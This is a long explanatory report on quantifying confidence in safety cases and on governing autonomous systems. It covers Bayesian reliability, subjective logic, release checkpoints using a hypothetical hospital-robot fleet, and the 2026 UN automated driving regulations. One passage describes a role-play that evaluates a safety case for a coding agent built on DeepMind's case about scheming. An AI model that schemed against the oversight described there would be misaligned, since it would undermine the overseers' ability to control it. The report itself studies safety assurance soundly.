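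More good evidence lowers confidence because the worst prior puts the remaining 10% of doubt on the possibility that version 3 was almost perfect and version 4 is just over the limit. A very long clean record fits that possibility better than any other. Zhao and colleagues report a similar paradox for cars. They reply that the assessor has expressed confidence in the new version only relative to the old one, and has not said whether it meets the goal.

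Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that missing statement. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and difficult situations fall from 14% of driving to 9%. The benefit of the old evidence levels off instead of reversing, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The car stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. For a retrained policy, an assessor would need a similar reason to believe that the new version is no worse, and a lower average error on a test set is a weaker reason than a count of rainy days.

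### When a clean record misleads

All these calculations assume that each hour or encounter is a test independent of the others. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens if the assessor slightly doubts this. In their example, a nuclear protection system may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor allows a 5% chance that successes cluster, so that one success makes the next more likely. As failure-free tests accumulate, conservative confidence that the system meets this target rises, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. If the clustering is strong enough, a system that misses the target can still have up to a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

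Salako and Zhao mention two ways this can happen. The tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or the method of judging them may overlook failures. In a hospital, for example, a nurse might blame the bed rail for a bruise that a robot caused. Suppose there is a 5% chance that injuries from the robots are never reported to the maker. With the Gamma prior, the probability that the claim holds peaks at about 0.92 after 300,000 hours without a reported injury. It falls to 0.81 by 2 million hours, because broken reporting has become a more likely explanation for the perfect record.

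More hours of operation can't fix this, but checking the reporting can. The maker could compare hospital injury records with robot logs, or have staff file some test reports and see how many arrive. If that reduced the doubt about the reporting from 5% to 0.5%, the probability after 200,000 hours would be almost 0.95 again.

The logs also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses the example of a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can intervene unnecessarily or miss a danger, and a log that records only "four errors in 50,000 decisions" does not show how many of each occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The log should record the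 software version, the conditions and the data the monitor received. Those data matter most after an intervention, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

### Subjective logic

Many claims in a safety case are not about a rate that anyone can count in hours. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with opinions about such claims. An opinion divides a total of 1 between belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it, and a constant $W$ that is usually 2, the shares are

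$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

A claim with one observation for and one against has a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5. After 1,000 of each, belief and disbelief are both almost 0.5 and uncertainty is close to zero. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply this method to the test results of their traffic-cone detector and get a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001, before adding uncertainty about the test data.

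While the car drives, a safety performance indicator checks every camera frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. Each group of ten frames produces a new opinion, and an update rule combines it with the existing one in two steps. It first pools the evidence, which reduces uncertainty. If there were violations, it then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the share of disbelief in the new opinion. An invented example starts from a weakly supported claim:

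| Step | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinion | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ten frames without a violation | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Ten more with three violations, after pooling | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| The same ten frames, after the penalty | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Ordinary counting would give 0.80. Herd and colleagues add the penalty so that a violation has an immediate effect even when a long good record would otherwise outweigh it. With the penalty, the belief is no longer a probability in the usual sense, so claims with a belief of 0.60 need not be true 60% of the time.

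The method was tested in three simulated drives. In one with repeated violations, uncertainty fell and belief moved to disbelief. In a stretch without violations, uncertainty fell and belief rose. In a short night drive, some uncertainty remained because there was too little evidence, and a single confidence figure would have hidden this. The method therefore behaves as its designers intended, but the drives don't show that the resulting numbers are right.

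The method may overstate confidence in the cone detector. It assumes that the groups of frames are independent, but consecutive frames mostly show the same cones. A detector that misses four cones out of ten in every frame never causes a violation, so belief in the detector keeps growing. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so driving along an empty road raises belief in the detector. The simulator records where every cone is, but on a real road something else has to detect the cones that the detector missed. The researchers mention the independence assumption and the difficulty of setting thresholds.

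*CUBICS* combines subjective logic with Bayesian statistics and keeps a separate failure estimate for each kind of situation. That should at least prevent good results on empty roads from hiding failures at roadworks.

### Tests of proposed confidence measures

The best-known criticism of such numbers is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a whole safety argument. They rebuilt the inventors' examples, changed them slightly and looked for implausible results. Nine of the methods gave implausible results, and two of the other three had no worked example to rebuild.

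One method calculated 89% confidence that a system was safe, given 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the method still gave 86%. In another method, they merged 19 well-controlled hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the calculated confidence in its safety fell from 0.77 to 0.08.

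They also tested a method based on subjective logic on an argument about an airport X-ray machine. They imagined a complete proof that the software was correct, with 5% doubt about the proof tools, followed by a failed test. Belief and disbelief in the software's correctness were then both 0.49, but belief in the machine's safety was 0.90. Herd and colleagues' penalty would cut belief in the software to about 0.02, but belief in the machine's safety would still be about 0.82. It stays high because the method treats correct software and a working timer interlock as alternatives, either of which is enough. No update rule can correct a mistake in the argument's structure.

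Bloomfield and Rushby, the originators of Assurance 2.0, answer these criticisms in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). They would calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound and resolving every serious defeater. A failed test or an untrustworthy hazard list would stop the process before it produced a number that could be misinterpreted. This answers the counterexamples well, but it also means the number can't replace the review, because most of the work happens before the calculation.

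No one yet knows whether numerical confidence scores improve decisions. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts get similar scores for the same argument, whether equally good arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby do not settle these questions in their reply, and they acknowledge that practitioners in several studies showed little enthusiasm for quantitative methods. They also point out that words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

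This criticism applies less to the injury-rate calculations, because injuries can be counted, but false precision is still a danger. The same 200,000 injury-free hours give a probability of 0.95 with the Gamma prior, and conservative inference gives 0.98 or 0.86, depending on whether the assessor was 90% or 50% sure of the design goal. Reporting any of these to three decimal places would be unjustified. An assessor can instead show the results for several defensible priors and check whether they all lead to the same decision.

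### A number for the certifier

A certifier has little reason to accept a single confidence score for a whole safety case. For a claim about an injury rate, the most practical number is probably how many injury-free hours the current version must complete, because the certifier can audit hours and the maker can't raise them by adjusting a prior. The certifier would set this requirement in advance, using the most cautious prior it considers reasonable, and would state separately how many hours from earlier versions it accepts and why. The requirement also needs a rule for what happens after an injury.

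Even 95% confidence is not enough information without an estimate of how bad things would be in the other 5% of cases. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

$$R=P_{ok}R_{ok}+(1-P_{ok})R_{\neg ok}$$

Here $P_{ok}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, and the other two terms on the right are the risks if it is correct and if it isn't. If the limit is one injury per 100,000 hours, robots that satisfy the claim just meet it, and robots that don't are ten times worse, then the expected rate at 95% confidence is 1.45 injuries per 100,000 hours, which is above the limit. If robots that satisfy the claim are five times better than the limit and the others are no better than before, the expected rate is 0.69. A maker therefore needs either a margin below the limit or evidence that the robots can't be much worse than claimed.

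A small first deployment reduces the harm if the safety claim is wrong, but it produces little evidence about rare injuries. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes using safe operation at one scale to justify the next. Twenty robots with ten times the permitted injury rate would hurt about one person in 50 days, whereas 200 would hurt about ten. But 50 injury-free days with 20 robots raise the probability that the claim is true only from 0.63 to 0.67.

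The certifier could also ask for a forecast of the chance that nobody will be injured before the next review. With the Gamma prior and 200,000 injury-free hours, this is 75% for the next 50 days and 29% for the next year. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case values for such forecasts. Forecasts have an advantage over confidence in a claim because they can be compared with what happens within weeks. A regulator who collected them from many fleets could check whether about three quarters of the periods with a 75% forecast pass without an injury, and could give less weight to makers whose forecasts were too optimistic.

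## Governance checkpoints and who decides

After one injury in 200,000 hours, the probability that the hypothetical hospital robots meet their limit is 0.80. Someone still has to decide at a governance checkpoint whether the robots should go back to work the next morning.

### What a checkpoint consists of

The maker has to write down in advance what will trigger the checkpoint, who decides and what the decision-maker must see. For the robots, the checkpoint for too many close passes in one hospital might look like this:

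| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Four or more passes closer than 0.3 metres in a week |
| Evidence | Logs and pictures of each pass, the installed software version, and any changes on the wards |
| Decision-maker | The maker's head of safety or a named deputy, after hearing the hospital |
| Permitted decisions | Continue; narrow the use to certain wards, hours or speeds; go back to the previous version; stop |
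| Deadline | 24 hours. Until then the robots drive at 0.5 metres per second, and if nobody has decided by then, they stop |
| Record | The evidence seen, the decision, the reasons, any dissent and the date of the next check |

The deadline for a decision is easy to leave out. Without one, postponing the decision has the same effect as deciding to continue, but nobody has to sign off on it.

Decision-makers have many useful options between continuing and stopping. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, Waymo, approves new software for its driverless taxis in the United States. Waymo uses 12 criteria, such as predicted collision risk and compliance with traffic rules, and each has an owner who writes a report. A committee of senior leaders uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board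 also sets the conditions of the release, including the weather it covers, how quickly it reaches the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how that mileage is split between cities.

At Waymo, failing a single criterion doesn't automatically block a release, although single events have blocked releases. The board can therefore weigh a poor result against good ones, but a board with this discretion could also rationalize a poor result. Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, so outsiders can't tell from their account how close a release came to missing one.

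### Scheduled and triggered checkpoints

Scheduled checkpoints come before a release, before the system enters a wider domain, and at fixed intervals. Triggered checkpoints follow a breached indicator, an incident, a change of surroundings or a software update. Before a release, the old version stays in place until somebody approves the new one, so a delay costs money. After an incident, the system that may be unsafe is already running, so a delay can cause injuries. The robots in the example therefore slow down before anyone meets to review them.

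Periodic reviews suit questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether an organisation still follows its own procedures. In May 2026, Germany and the UK proposed adding a periodic review to UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), manufacturers would have to show at least every three years that their safety management system still complies. A maker that retrains its robots every three months would release 12 versions between two such reviews, so it also needs reviews triggered by specific events.

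*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that permission to operate should last only while its conditions hold. An authority could suspend or withdraw it after a serious incident, after a change beyond the approved scope, when a regulator sets new thresholds, or when evidence turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete. Faulty evidence can be grounds even if nothing has happened in the wards, for instance if the maker learns that its supervised trials took place at night in empty corridors. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds new information about threats as a trigger. If another company's robot has the same laser scanner as the hospital robots and fails to detect someone in dark clothing, the hospital robots' maker should review its own case, even if its counts are normal.

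### The safety management system

A safety management system sets out who may make these decisions and how. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes such a system as a set of decision-making processes and procedures. UN News (2026) reports that the new UN rules for automated driving require an audited safety management system for the whole life cycle.

In American aviation, for example, eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the online text of the federal rules, requires a company to analyse the risks whenever it introduces or revises a system, develops an operating procedure, or finds a new hazard or a safeguard that doesn't work. The company must judge whether the remaining risk will be acceptable before it puts a new safeguard in place. It must specify which levels of management may accept a risk, and name an accountable executive who has final authority over operations and controls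 the money and staff.

The executive's control of the money matters because a safety director without a budget can object to a risk but can't pay to reduce it. But the executive probably also answers for profits. The rules partly offset this by requiring a confidential channel through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. A company that both designs and produces an aircraft must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. Companies must keep records of risk decisions for as long as the safeguard is relevant, and monitoring results for at least five years.

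The rules also require a company to warn others who could reduce a hazard. For the robots, these would include the hospital and perhaps its cleaning contractor. The hospital also needs a plan in case all its robots stop at once, because someone would still have to deliver the medicines. GlobalAutoRegs lists an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures among the amendments to the UN rules on automated driving that the European Commission proposed in October 2026.

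### ARC-2, a detailed set of triggers

Most published schemes name triggers without explaining how they fit together. Tord Eide and Einar Holt of Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems, go further in two drafts. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) attaches permission to one robot, one type of task and one site. The permission is provisional until the robot meets set thresholds. In a care home, for example, it might have to complete 400 supervised hours with at most one intervention, or 0.25 per 100 hours. A robot that needs help three times as often as this limit would still pass about 20% of the time. The thresholds are proposals and have not been empirically validated.

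A near miss automatically suspends the permission. If every close pass counted as a near miss, a hospital fleet exactly at its limit would have about 14 suspensions a week, so the suspension rate depends heavily on how a near miss is defined.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, turn to what happens after certification. They define compliance as distance from a certified baseline:

$$\Delta(t)=\inf_{b\in B}\lVert S(t)-b\rVert$$

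Here $S(t)$ is the state of the system at time $t$, and $B$ is the whole region of states that the certification covers. The distance is zero inside the region and grows as the system moves away from it. Nobody can calculate it as one number, as Eide and Holt acknowledge, so in practice a set of indicators stands in for it. Four triggers lead to different responses:

| Trigger | Invented example | Response |
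|---|---|---|
| Breach of an absolute safety limit, such as a collision, excessive force or sudden departure from the approved conditions | A robot presses against someone's leg | The robot starts a safe stopping procedure at once, whatever the other readings |
| Extreme decline in one capability | A robot no longer recognises wheelchairs, but everything else works | Narrower permission at once, then re-evaluation |
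| A "spiral", in which several subsystems get worse together, by a large amount and quickly | Detection, braking and route planning all deteriorate in the week after an update | Narrower permission and re-evaluation, then suspension and, if necessary, withdrawal |
| High weighted total of smaller deviations | Slightly more emergency stops and slightly closer passes | More monitoring or supervision, or reduced use |

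The second trigger is there because a scheme that looked only for spirals would ignore a robot with one disastrous fault.

ARC-2 ties permission to the worst confirmed result, because a good average can hide very poor performance in one situation. It quarantines a single bad reading until a second one confirms it or someone shows it wasn't a measurement error. Otherwise faulty readings would accumulate and permission could only shrink. If one reading in 1,000 is faulty and the maker takes ten a day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 97%.

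Quarantine is risky when the failure is real but rare. If a robot overlooks a wheelchair once in 50 trials, a repeat trial will succeed 98% of the time. Checking the recording is therefore much better than repeating the trial, and the maker could keep the robot at low speed until somebody has checked it. Eide and Holt do not specify how long the quarantine should last.

When a robot's surroundings change gradually, Eide and Holt call for recertification or revised conditions of approval, with no tighter limits in the meantime. They reason that the baseline no longer fits, though the robot itself hasn't got worse. That diagnosis is sensible, but I think the interim response is wrong. If a hospital becomes busier, its robots will injure people more often during recertification, so the maker should restrict them to quieter hours until it is finished.

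Withdrawing permission from a robot halfway through lifting a patient could cause the injury that the rule is meant to prevent. Under the draft, the robot should therefore slow down, reach a safe intermediate state and hand over to a qualified person. If nobody comes in time, it should make a controlled stop. A breach of an absolute safety limit may still require an immediate stop.

A permission narrows automatically after a confirmed breach, but widening one always requires a human review. A suspended robot can regain its permission by working first with a person confirming each consequential action, then under full supervision. An audit then has to establish what went wrong and whether the maker has fixed it. As Eide and Holt point out, operators who expect every suspension to be permanent will try to avoid detection, which is a good reason to offer this path.

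ARC-2 has no field results. Eide and Holt haven't tested the triggers in simulation either, and they have no data for setting thresholds. They also leave open which duties belong to the maker and which to the operator, which the hospital would want to know before the first robot arrives.

### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A checkpoint is of little use if the person who signs off doesn't understand the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lack of understanding is becoming more likely, because companies release systems faster and AI can write documents that seem coherent without anyone understanding them. The paper presents a method for showing that a decision-maker understands enough, and four people tried it in a 12-week role-play.

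An invented company, whose robots share workspaces with people, wanted an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. The team first tried to build on Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, but that case relied on oversight inside Google. It also ruled out only "severe" harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while the invented company's limit was $10 million.

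The team couldn't justify deployment, so it considered an earlier decision instead. At a project gate, the head of product development would decide whether to keep funding the safety controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. This is a good use of a checkpoint because it identifies the work that remains before deployment. However, Barrett and colleagues note that the team never compared the cost of the controls with the expected benefit, which such a funding decision would require.

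The team also wrote tests for the decision-maker. In one, the decision-maker has to explain the oversight argument unaided to someone unfamiliar with it. In another, an expert changes one assumption, and the decision-maker has to record a prediction of the consequences before hearing the answer. In a third, an expert plants an error in the safety case and the decision-maker has to find it. A register lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on each item.

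Nobody took the tests, so the trial shows that a team can write them but not that they distinguish decision-makers who understand the case from those who don't. Team members reported that preparing the tests exposed gaps in their own understanding of the case, even though they had worked on it. An executive who sees the case for an hour before the meeting would probably have more gaps.

### One update, gate by gate

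Suppose the maker of the hospital robots retrains version 3 of its navigation policy in 2027. A release board of three people decides at each gate. They are the head of safety, an engineer who didn't work on the update, and a nurse manager from one of the hospitals. The dates and results are all invented:

| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A list of what differs in version 4 | All gates apply, and the board fixes the targets for each |
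| 12 March | Simulation stress tests | Start supervised trials |
| 16 April | 30,000 trial encounters without a contact | Release in two of the 20 hospitals |
| 29 April | Four close passes in one hospital within three days | Return that hospital to version 3 |
| 7 May | The policy misreads reflections on a newly polished floor | Return the other hospital to version 3 and retrain |
| 2 July | Version 5 passes new stress tests, with polished floors, and 30,000 new trial encounters without a contact | Release in the same two hospitals |
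| 2 August | Two close passes in 56,000 encounters | Extend to ten hospitals from 9 August |
| 6 September | 13 close passes in 280,000 encounters | Extend to all 20 hospitals |

A predetermined change control plan, approved in advance, could shorten this process for smaller changes.

Commercial pressure is strongest on 16 April, because the sales team has promised version 4 to every hospital by the end of the month and the trials have gone well. The targets help the board resist this pressure because it fixed them before anyone knew the results. Waymo also sets its targets before each evaluation cycle and approves them through a separate process. The partial release gives the board an option between full approval and refusal, and it means that only 20 robots run version 4 on the polished floor.

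The head of safety can resist the sales team only if the head of product doesn't decide promotions in the safety team. The role-play by Barrett and colleagues had this weakness because its decision-maker was responsible for product development and the decision was meant to speed it up. At Waymo, a separate team writes the safety case, the owners of the methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. The nurse manager on the robots' board doesn't work for the maker, and hospital staff should be able to stop the robots without asking the maker first.

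On 29 April, somebody on the product team suggests raising the hospital threshold from four close passes to six, because newly polished floors are unusual. If the robots were exactly at their limit, a given hospital would see four or more close passes by chance in only about one week in 170, so the flag is worth investigating. Loosening a threshold after a breach can also make a real increase harder to detect. If the maker raised the weekly threshold for the whole fleet from 21 to 25, the chance of catching a doubled rate within a week would fall from 93% to 74%, and the chance of catching a rate 1.5 times the limit would fall from 53% to 22%.

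Some thresholds are too strict, so a permanent ban on changing them would be a mistake. The maker can instead forbid changes while a breach is open, and require the board to see how many past alarms the new threshold would have missed. ARC-2 also keeps the raw logs unalterable and separate from the thresholds in force, and makes every confirmed failure that led to recertification a compulsory test. Version 5 therefore has to pass on polished floors, even if people consider them unusual.

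By the autumn the board has approved several releases in a row, and its meetings have become shorter. As long as the updates are good, a careful board and one that signs everything produce the same record, but planting errors can reveal the difference. A board that notices 80% of errors would miss three planted ones in a row less than 1% of the time, so three misses would be strong evidence that it has stopped reading. The maker has to tell the board about each planted error before the decision takes effect. Board members could also forecast the number of close passes in the first four weeks and compare their forecasts with the logs, as in the prediction test.

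Even after careful approvals, the injury claim remains unproven for months. By 6 September, version 5 has worked about 35,000 of the 300,000 injury-free hours it needs to support the claim. Even if the whole fleet runs it, version 5 can't complete the rest before 17 January 2028, and version 6 may replace it first.

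## Automated vehicles and approval based on a safety case

Governments have agreed on rules for self-driving vehicles under which a public authority examines the manufacturer's safety case, checks the organisation behind it and receives reports once the vehicles are on the road. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 as two texts with nearly the same technical content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The release board for the hospital robots, by contrast, includes nobody from a public authority.

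### Two agreements

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that regulations under this agreement are legally binding and that members recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with an approval from one member can sell the vehicle in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also covers the United States, Canada and China. It is a model text with no legal force of its own. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, members should start incorporating all or part of the model into national rules after it is adopted, and a member that decides it cannot must give the World Forum its reason in writing.

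UNECE records that Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States voted for the model text, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Voting for a model text commits a country to little, and the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), expects the United States "almost certainly will not" copy this one into its regulations.

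The model text entered the global registry on the day of the vote. Regulation No. 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the United Nations started the six-month period for objections only on 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had estimated roughly one month. Even once the regulation is in force, a country can accept it but choose not to apply it yet. GlobalAutoRegs lists the official guidance on interpreting both texts for adoption in March 2027, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

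The guidance matters because of mutual recognition. Two authorities can reasonably disagree about the same safety case, whereas two laboratories that measure the brightness of the same headlamp will get about the same result. A manufacturer that can choose where to apply has a reason to pick the least demanding authority, and the other members then have to accept the approval. According to UNECE, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval granted elsewhere. The British representative answered that it applied only to authorities that grant approvals.

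### The standard and the safety management system

The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this includes both cars whose driver may look away on a motorway but must take over on request and vehicles that need no driver. Regulation No. 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

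The automated driving system (ADS) has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. Neither text sets a numerical threshold for this. Sidley quotes one of the general requirements, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Testing cannot prove that a system will never cause a collision, so the manufacturer has to replace this requirement with a claim that evidence can support.

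The result also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. Suppose drivers injure someone once per million kilometres on average, but only once per two million if drunk, tired and distracted drivers are left out. An automated car that injures someone once per 1.5 million kilometres is safer than the average driver but less safe than a competent and careful one. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, taking national differences into account. Two manufacturers with identical cars could therefore make different claims, and an authority would have to compare their definitions before comparing their results.

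The manufacturer's safety management system must undergo periodic independent audits, internal and external, according to Sidley. The duties also apply to suppliers, software developers and service providers, according to Mondaq.

An audit of this kind can establish that an organisation has the right processes, but it is harder to establish that they work. This problem came up in July during the drafting of the guidance. One of the proposals that GlobalAutoRegs lists would delete the expectation that staff competence be "actively developed and maintained through structured training", so that auditors would check whether training plans exist and someone maintains them. Another would replace a sentence about effective communication channels with one about whether such channels exist. Auditors can check existence more consistently, which helps when several countries have to trust one audit.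 But a company could pass with a hazard-reporting channel that nobody uses. An auditor could instead file a test report and see what happens to it, as the maker of the hospital robots might do with injury reports.

One management system can support approvals for many vehicle types, so a fault in it may affect all of them. Industry associations have objected to a proposal that a single authority issue both the certificates for a company's management systems and the vehicle approval. They expect the same system to be approved two or three times. They also point out that nobody has settled what happens to the other certificates if someone successfully challenges one.

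### The safety case and its tests

The safety case starts with a description of the operational design domain, including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. These conditions can depend on each other. For example, a car that can drive at 100 km/h in dry weather might have to go slower in heavy rain. A proposed change to the guidance, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies that the description should record such links between particular values. An authority that read only separate lists of permitted speeds and weather could approve a combination that nobody had tested.

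Under Regulation No. 185, the type approval authority reviews the case. In countries that use the model text, Inside Global Tech expects this task to fall to a designated assessor, depending on the jurisdiction. Several proposals from the European Commission fill in what the evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests should look like:

- Manufacturers can judge how much of the domain their tests cover by looking at the environment, the skills the system needs, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. A footnote acknowledges that none of these is enough alone.
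- People who take part in tests should resemble the people who will use the system, so a manufacturer should not test only with its own engineers.
- Manufacturers are encouraged to show the calculation behind the number of participants.
- Accreditation of the test laboratory is relevant but not obligatory.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed a rule for collisions during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's own tests. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the automated system contributed, show how it fixed the problem before approval. This is a sensible way to handle a defeater because the manufacturer must resolve the doubt before anyone relies on the safety case. However, the rule also gives manufacturers an incentive to define "contributed" narrowly. For example, a manufacturer could attribute a collision entirely to another driver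 who ran a red light, even though an attentive human might have braked in time.

The authority also runs confirmatory tests. Under the Commission's proposed explanation, assessors may choose scenarios from the safety case and test inside the domain, at its edge or outside it. The tests can be virtual if the simulator is suitable. These tests are far too few to estimate how safe the vehicle is. A system that fails in one relevant situation out of 20 would pass 20 independent tests about 36% of the time.

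Confirmatory tests are more useful as a check on the manufacturer's honesty and competence. If the manufacturer claims that the system fails in one situation out of 1,000, and the claim is true, 20 tests have only about a 2% chance of producing at least one failure. A failure would therefore give the authority good reason to doubt the claim and the evidence for it. Tests at the edge of the domain are probably the best use of a small testing budget, because they show whether the vehicle recognises that it is about to leave the conditions its safety case covers.

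### The data recorder

Vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-related data. According to Sidley's account of the draft, the data must be protected from manipulation, retrievable through an electronic interface and delivered in standard formats with the information needed to interpret them. An amendment to the model text requires camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to UNECE.

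At 100 km/h, a car covers about 195 metres in 7 seconds. A recording of that length is enough to show whether the car detected a stationary vehicle and when it braked. Investigators would need the manufacturer's own logs to identify a mistake made half a minute earlier, such as entering a closed lane.

Choosing what triggers the recorder is a harder problem, especially for lorries. The associations of carmakers and suppliers told the drafters that three of the existing triggers for heavy vehicles, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden deceleration occurs so often that storing data each time would be impractical over several months. A trigger based on a large change of speed could miss the most serious kind of collision, because a 40-tonne lorry that hits an 80 kg pedestrian loses only about 0.2% of its speed. The associations recommend combining the system's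 own collision detection with either the restraint system or a new independent trigger. The independent trigger seems much safer, since a system that failed to detect the pedestrian may also fail to detect the collision.

### Reporting from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authority. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes two classes of occurrence in the January draft, critical and significant. UNECE notes that collisions are reportable as critical occurrences. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. Some thresholds depend on whether a crash would trigger the vehicle's event recorder, so crashes that would not trigger it can go unreported.

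Failures that cause no crash are harder to define. SAE International proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows this. The proposal would spare authorities thousands of reports about cars that hesitated at junctions, but it leaves the analysis to the manufacturer. Suppose five manufacturers each find two cases a year in which a car overlooked a lowered level-crossing barrier and nobody was hurt. Each might conclude that two cases in millions of kilometres are not an unreasonable risk, and the authority would never learn that there had been ten. If manufacturers sent a short report of every such case, without judging its risk, the authority could count them all.

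### Keeping the case current after approval

Both texts connect monitoring to the safety case. Sidley describes a duty for manufacturers to refine their understanding of the hazards using what they learn once vehicles are in service. This connection is looser than in Denney, Pai and Habli's dynamic safety case, where specific measurements lead to specific changes in the argument. When the Commission revised the explanation of reportable occurrences in April, it clarified how reporting leads to analysis, system updates and improvement. According to UNECE, it also removed the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation. The guidance as a whole cannot add obligations to the regulations.

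The framework also prohibits self-modifying AI, according to Mondaq. A car may not rewrite its own driving software on the road, so changes must come in new versions that engineers can test. This makes a safety case much easier to maintain, because engineers can match every report from the road to a specific version.

The drafters have listed many questions about the period after approval for further work:

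| Event after approval | What the manufacturer does | What the drafters still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A collision | Investigates it, reports it and reviews the hazards | How to treat a car that stopped in a dangerous place and was then hit |
| The car stops itself because it cannot continue safely | Follows the response described in its safety case | Whether to deactivate the feature afterwards, and what to record and report |
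| A software update | Assesses the change under its own processes | The thresholds for updates |
| A rise in near misses | Monitors and investigates | The role of leading indicators |
| A failure across the whole fleet | Relies on its safety management system | Whether to require an emergency recovery plan |

The threshold at which an update needs the authority's review matters most for a safety case that keeps changing. Under UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer normally notifies the authority of a change to an approved type, and the authority decides whether it can extend the approval or needs new tests. This works for a new headlamp every few years. With a new driving model every month, the authority would either have to work continuously with the developers or approve most changes with little scrutiny.

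The Netherlands has suggested addressing this with an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. An authority would audit how the company changes its models, so it would not have to approve each new one. That could work if the audited process includes releasing new versions in stages. An audit of the retraining process would probably not have found the hospital robots' trouble with polished floors, which the release in two hospitals exposed within two weeks.

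### What the second phase reopens

Work on a second phase began before the regulation entered into force. The new drafting group meets for the first time in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its terms of reference require draft amendments by January 2029. A separate workshop, which first met on 15 October, lets authorities compare how they apply the rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

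Britain found that the requirements sections do not match the assessment section. Some requirements have no assessment provision, so an authority has no instructions for checking them. An authority could also look for something that nobody told the manufacturer to do, because some assessment provisions match no requirement. Britain asked whether the drafters should align the assessment section, simplify it or remove it. The mismatch is serious because one authority might refuse approval over a missing item that another never looks for, and mutual recognition would then favour the authority that doesn't check.

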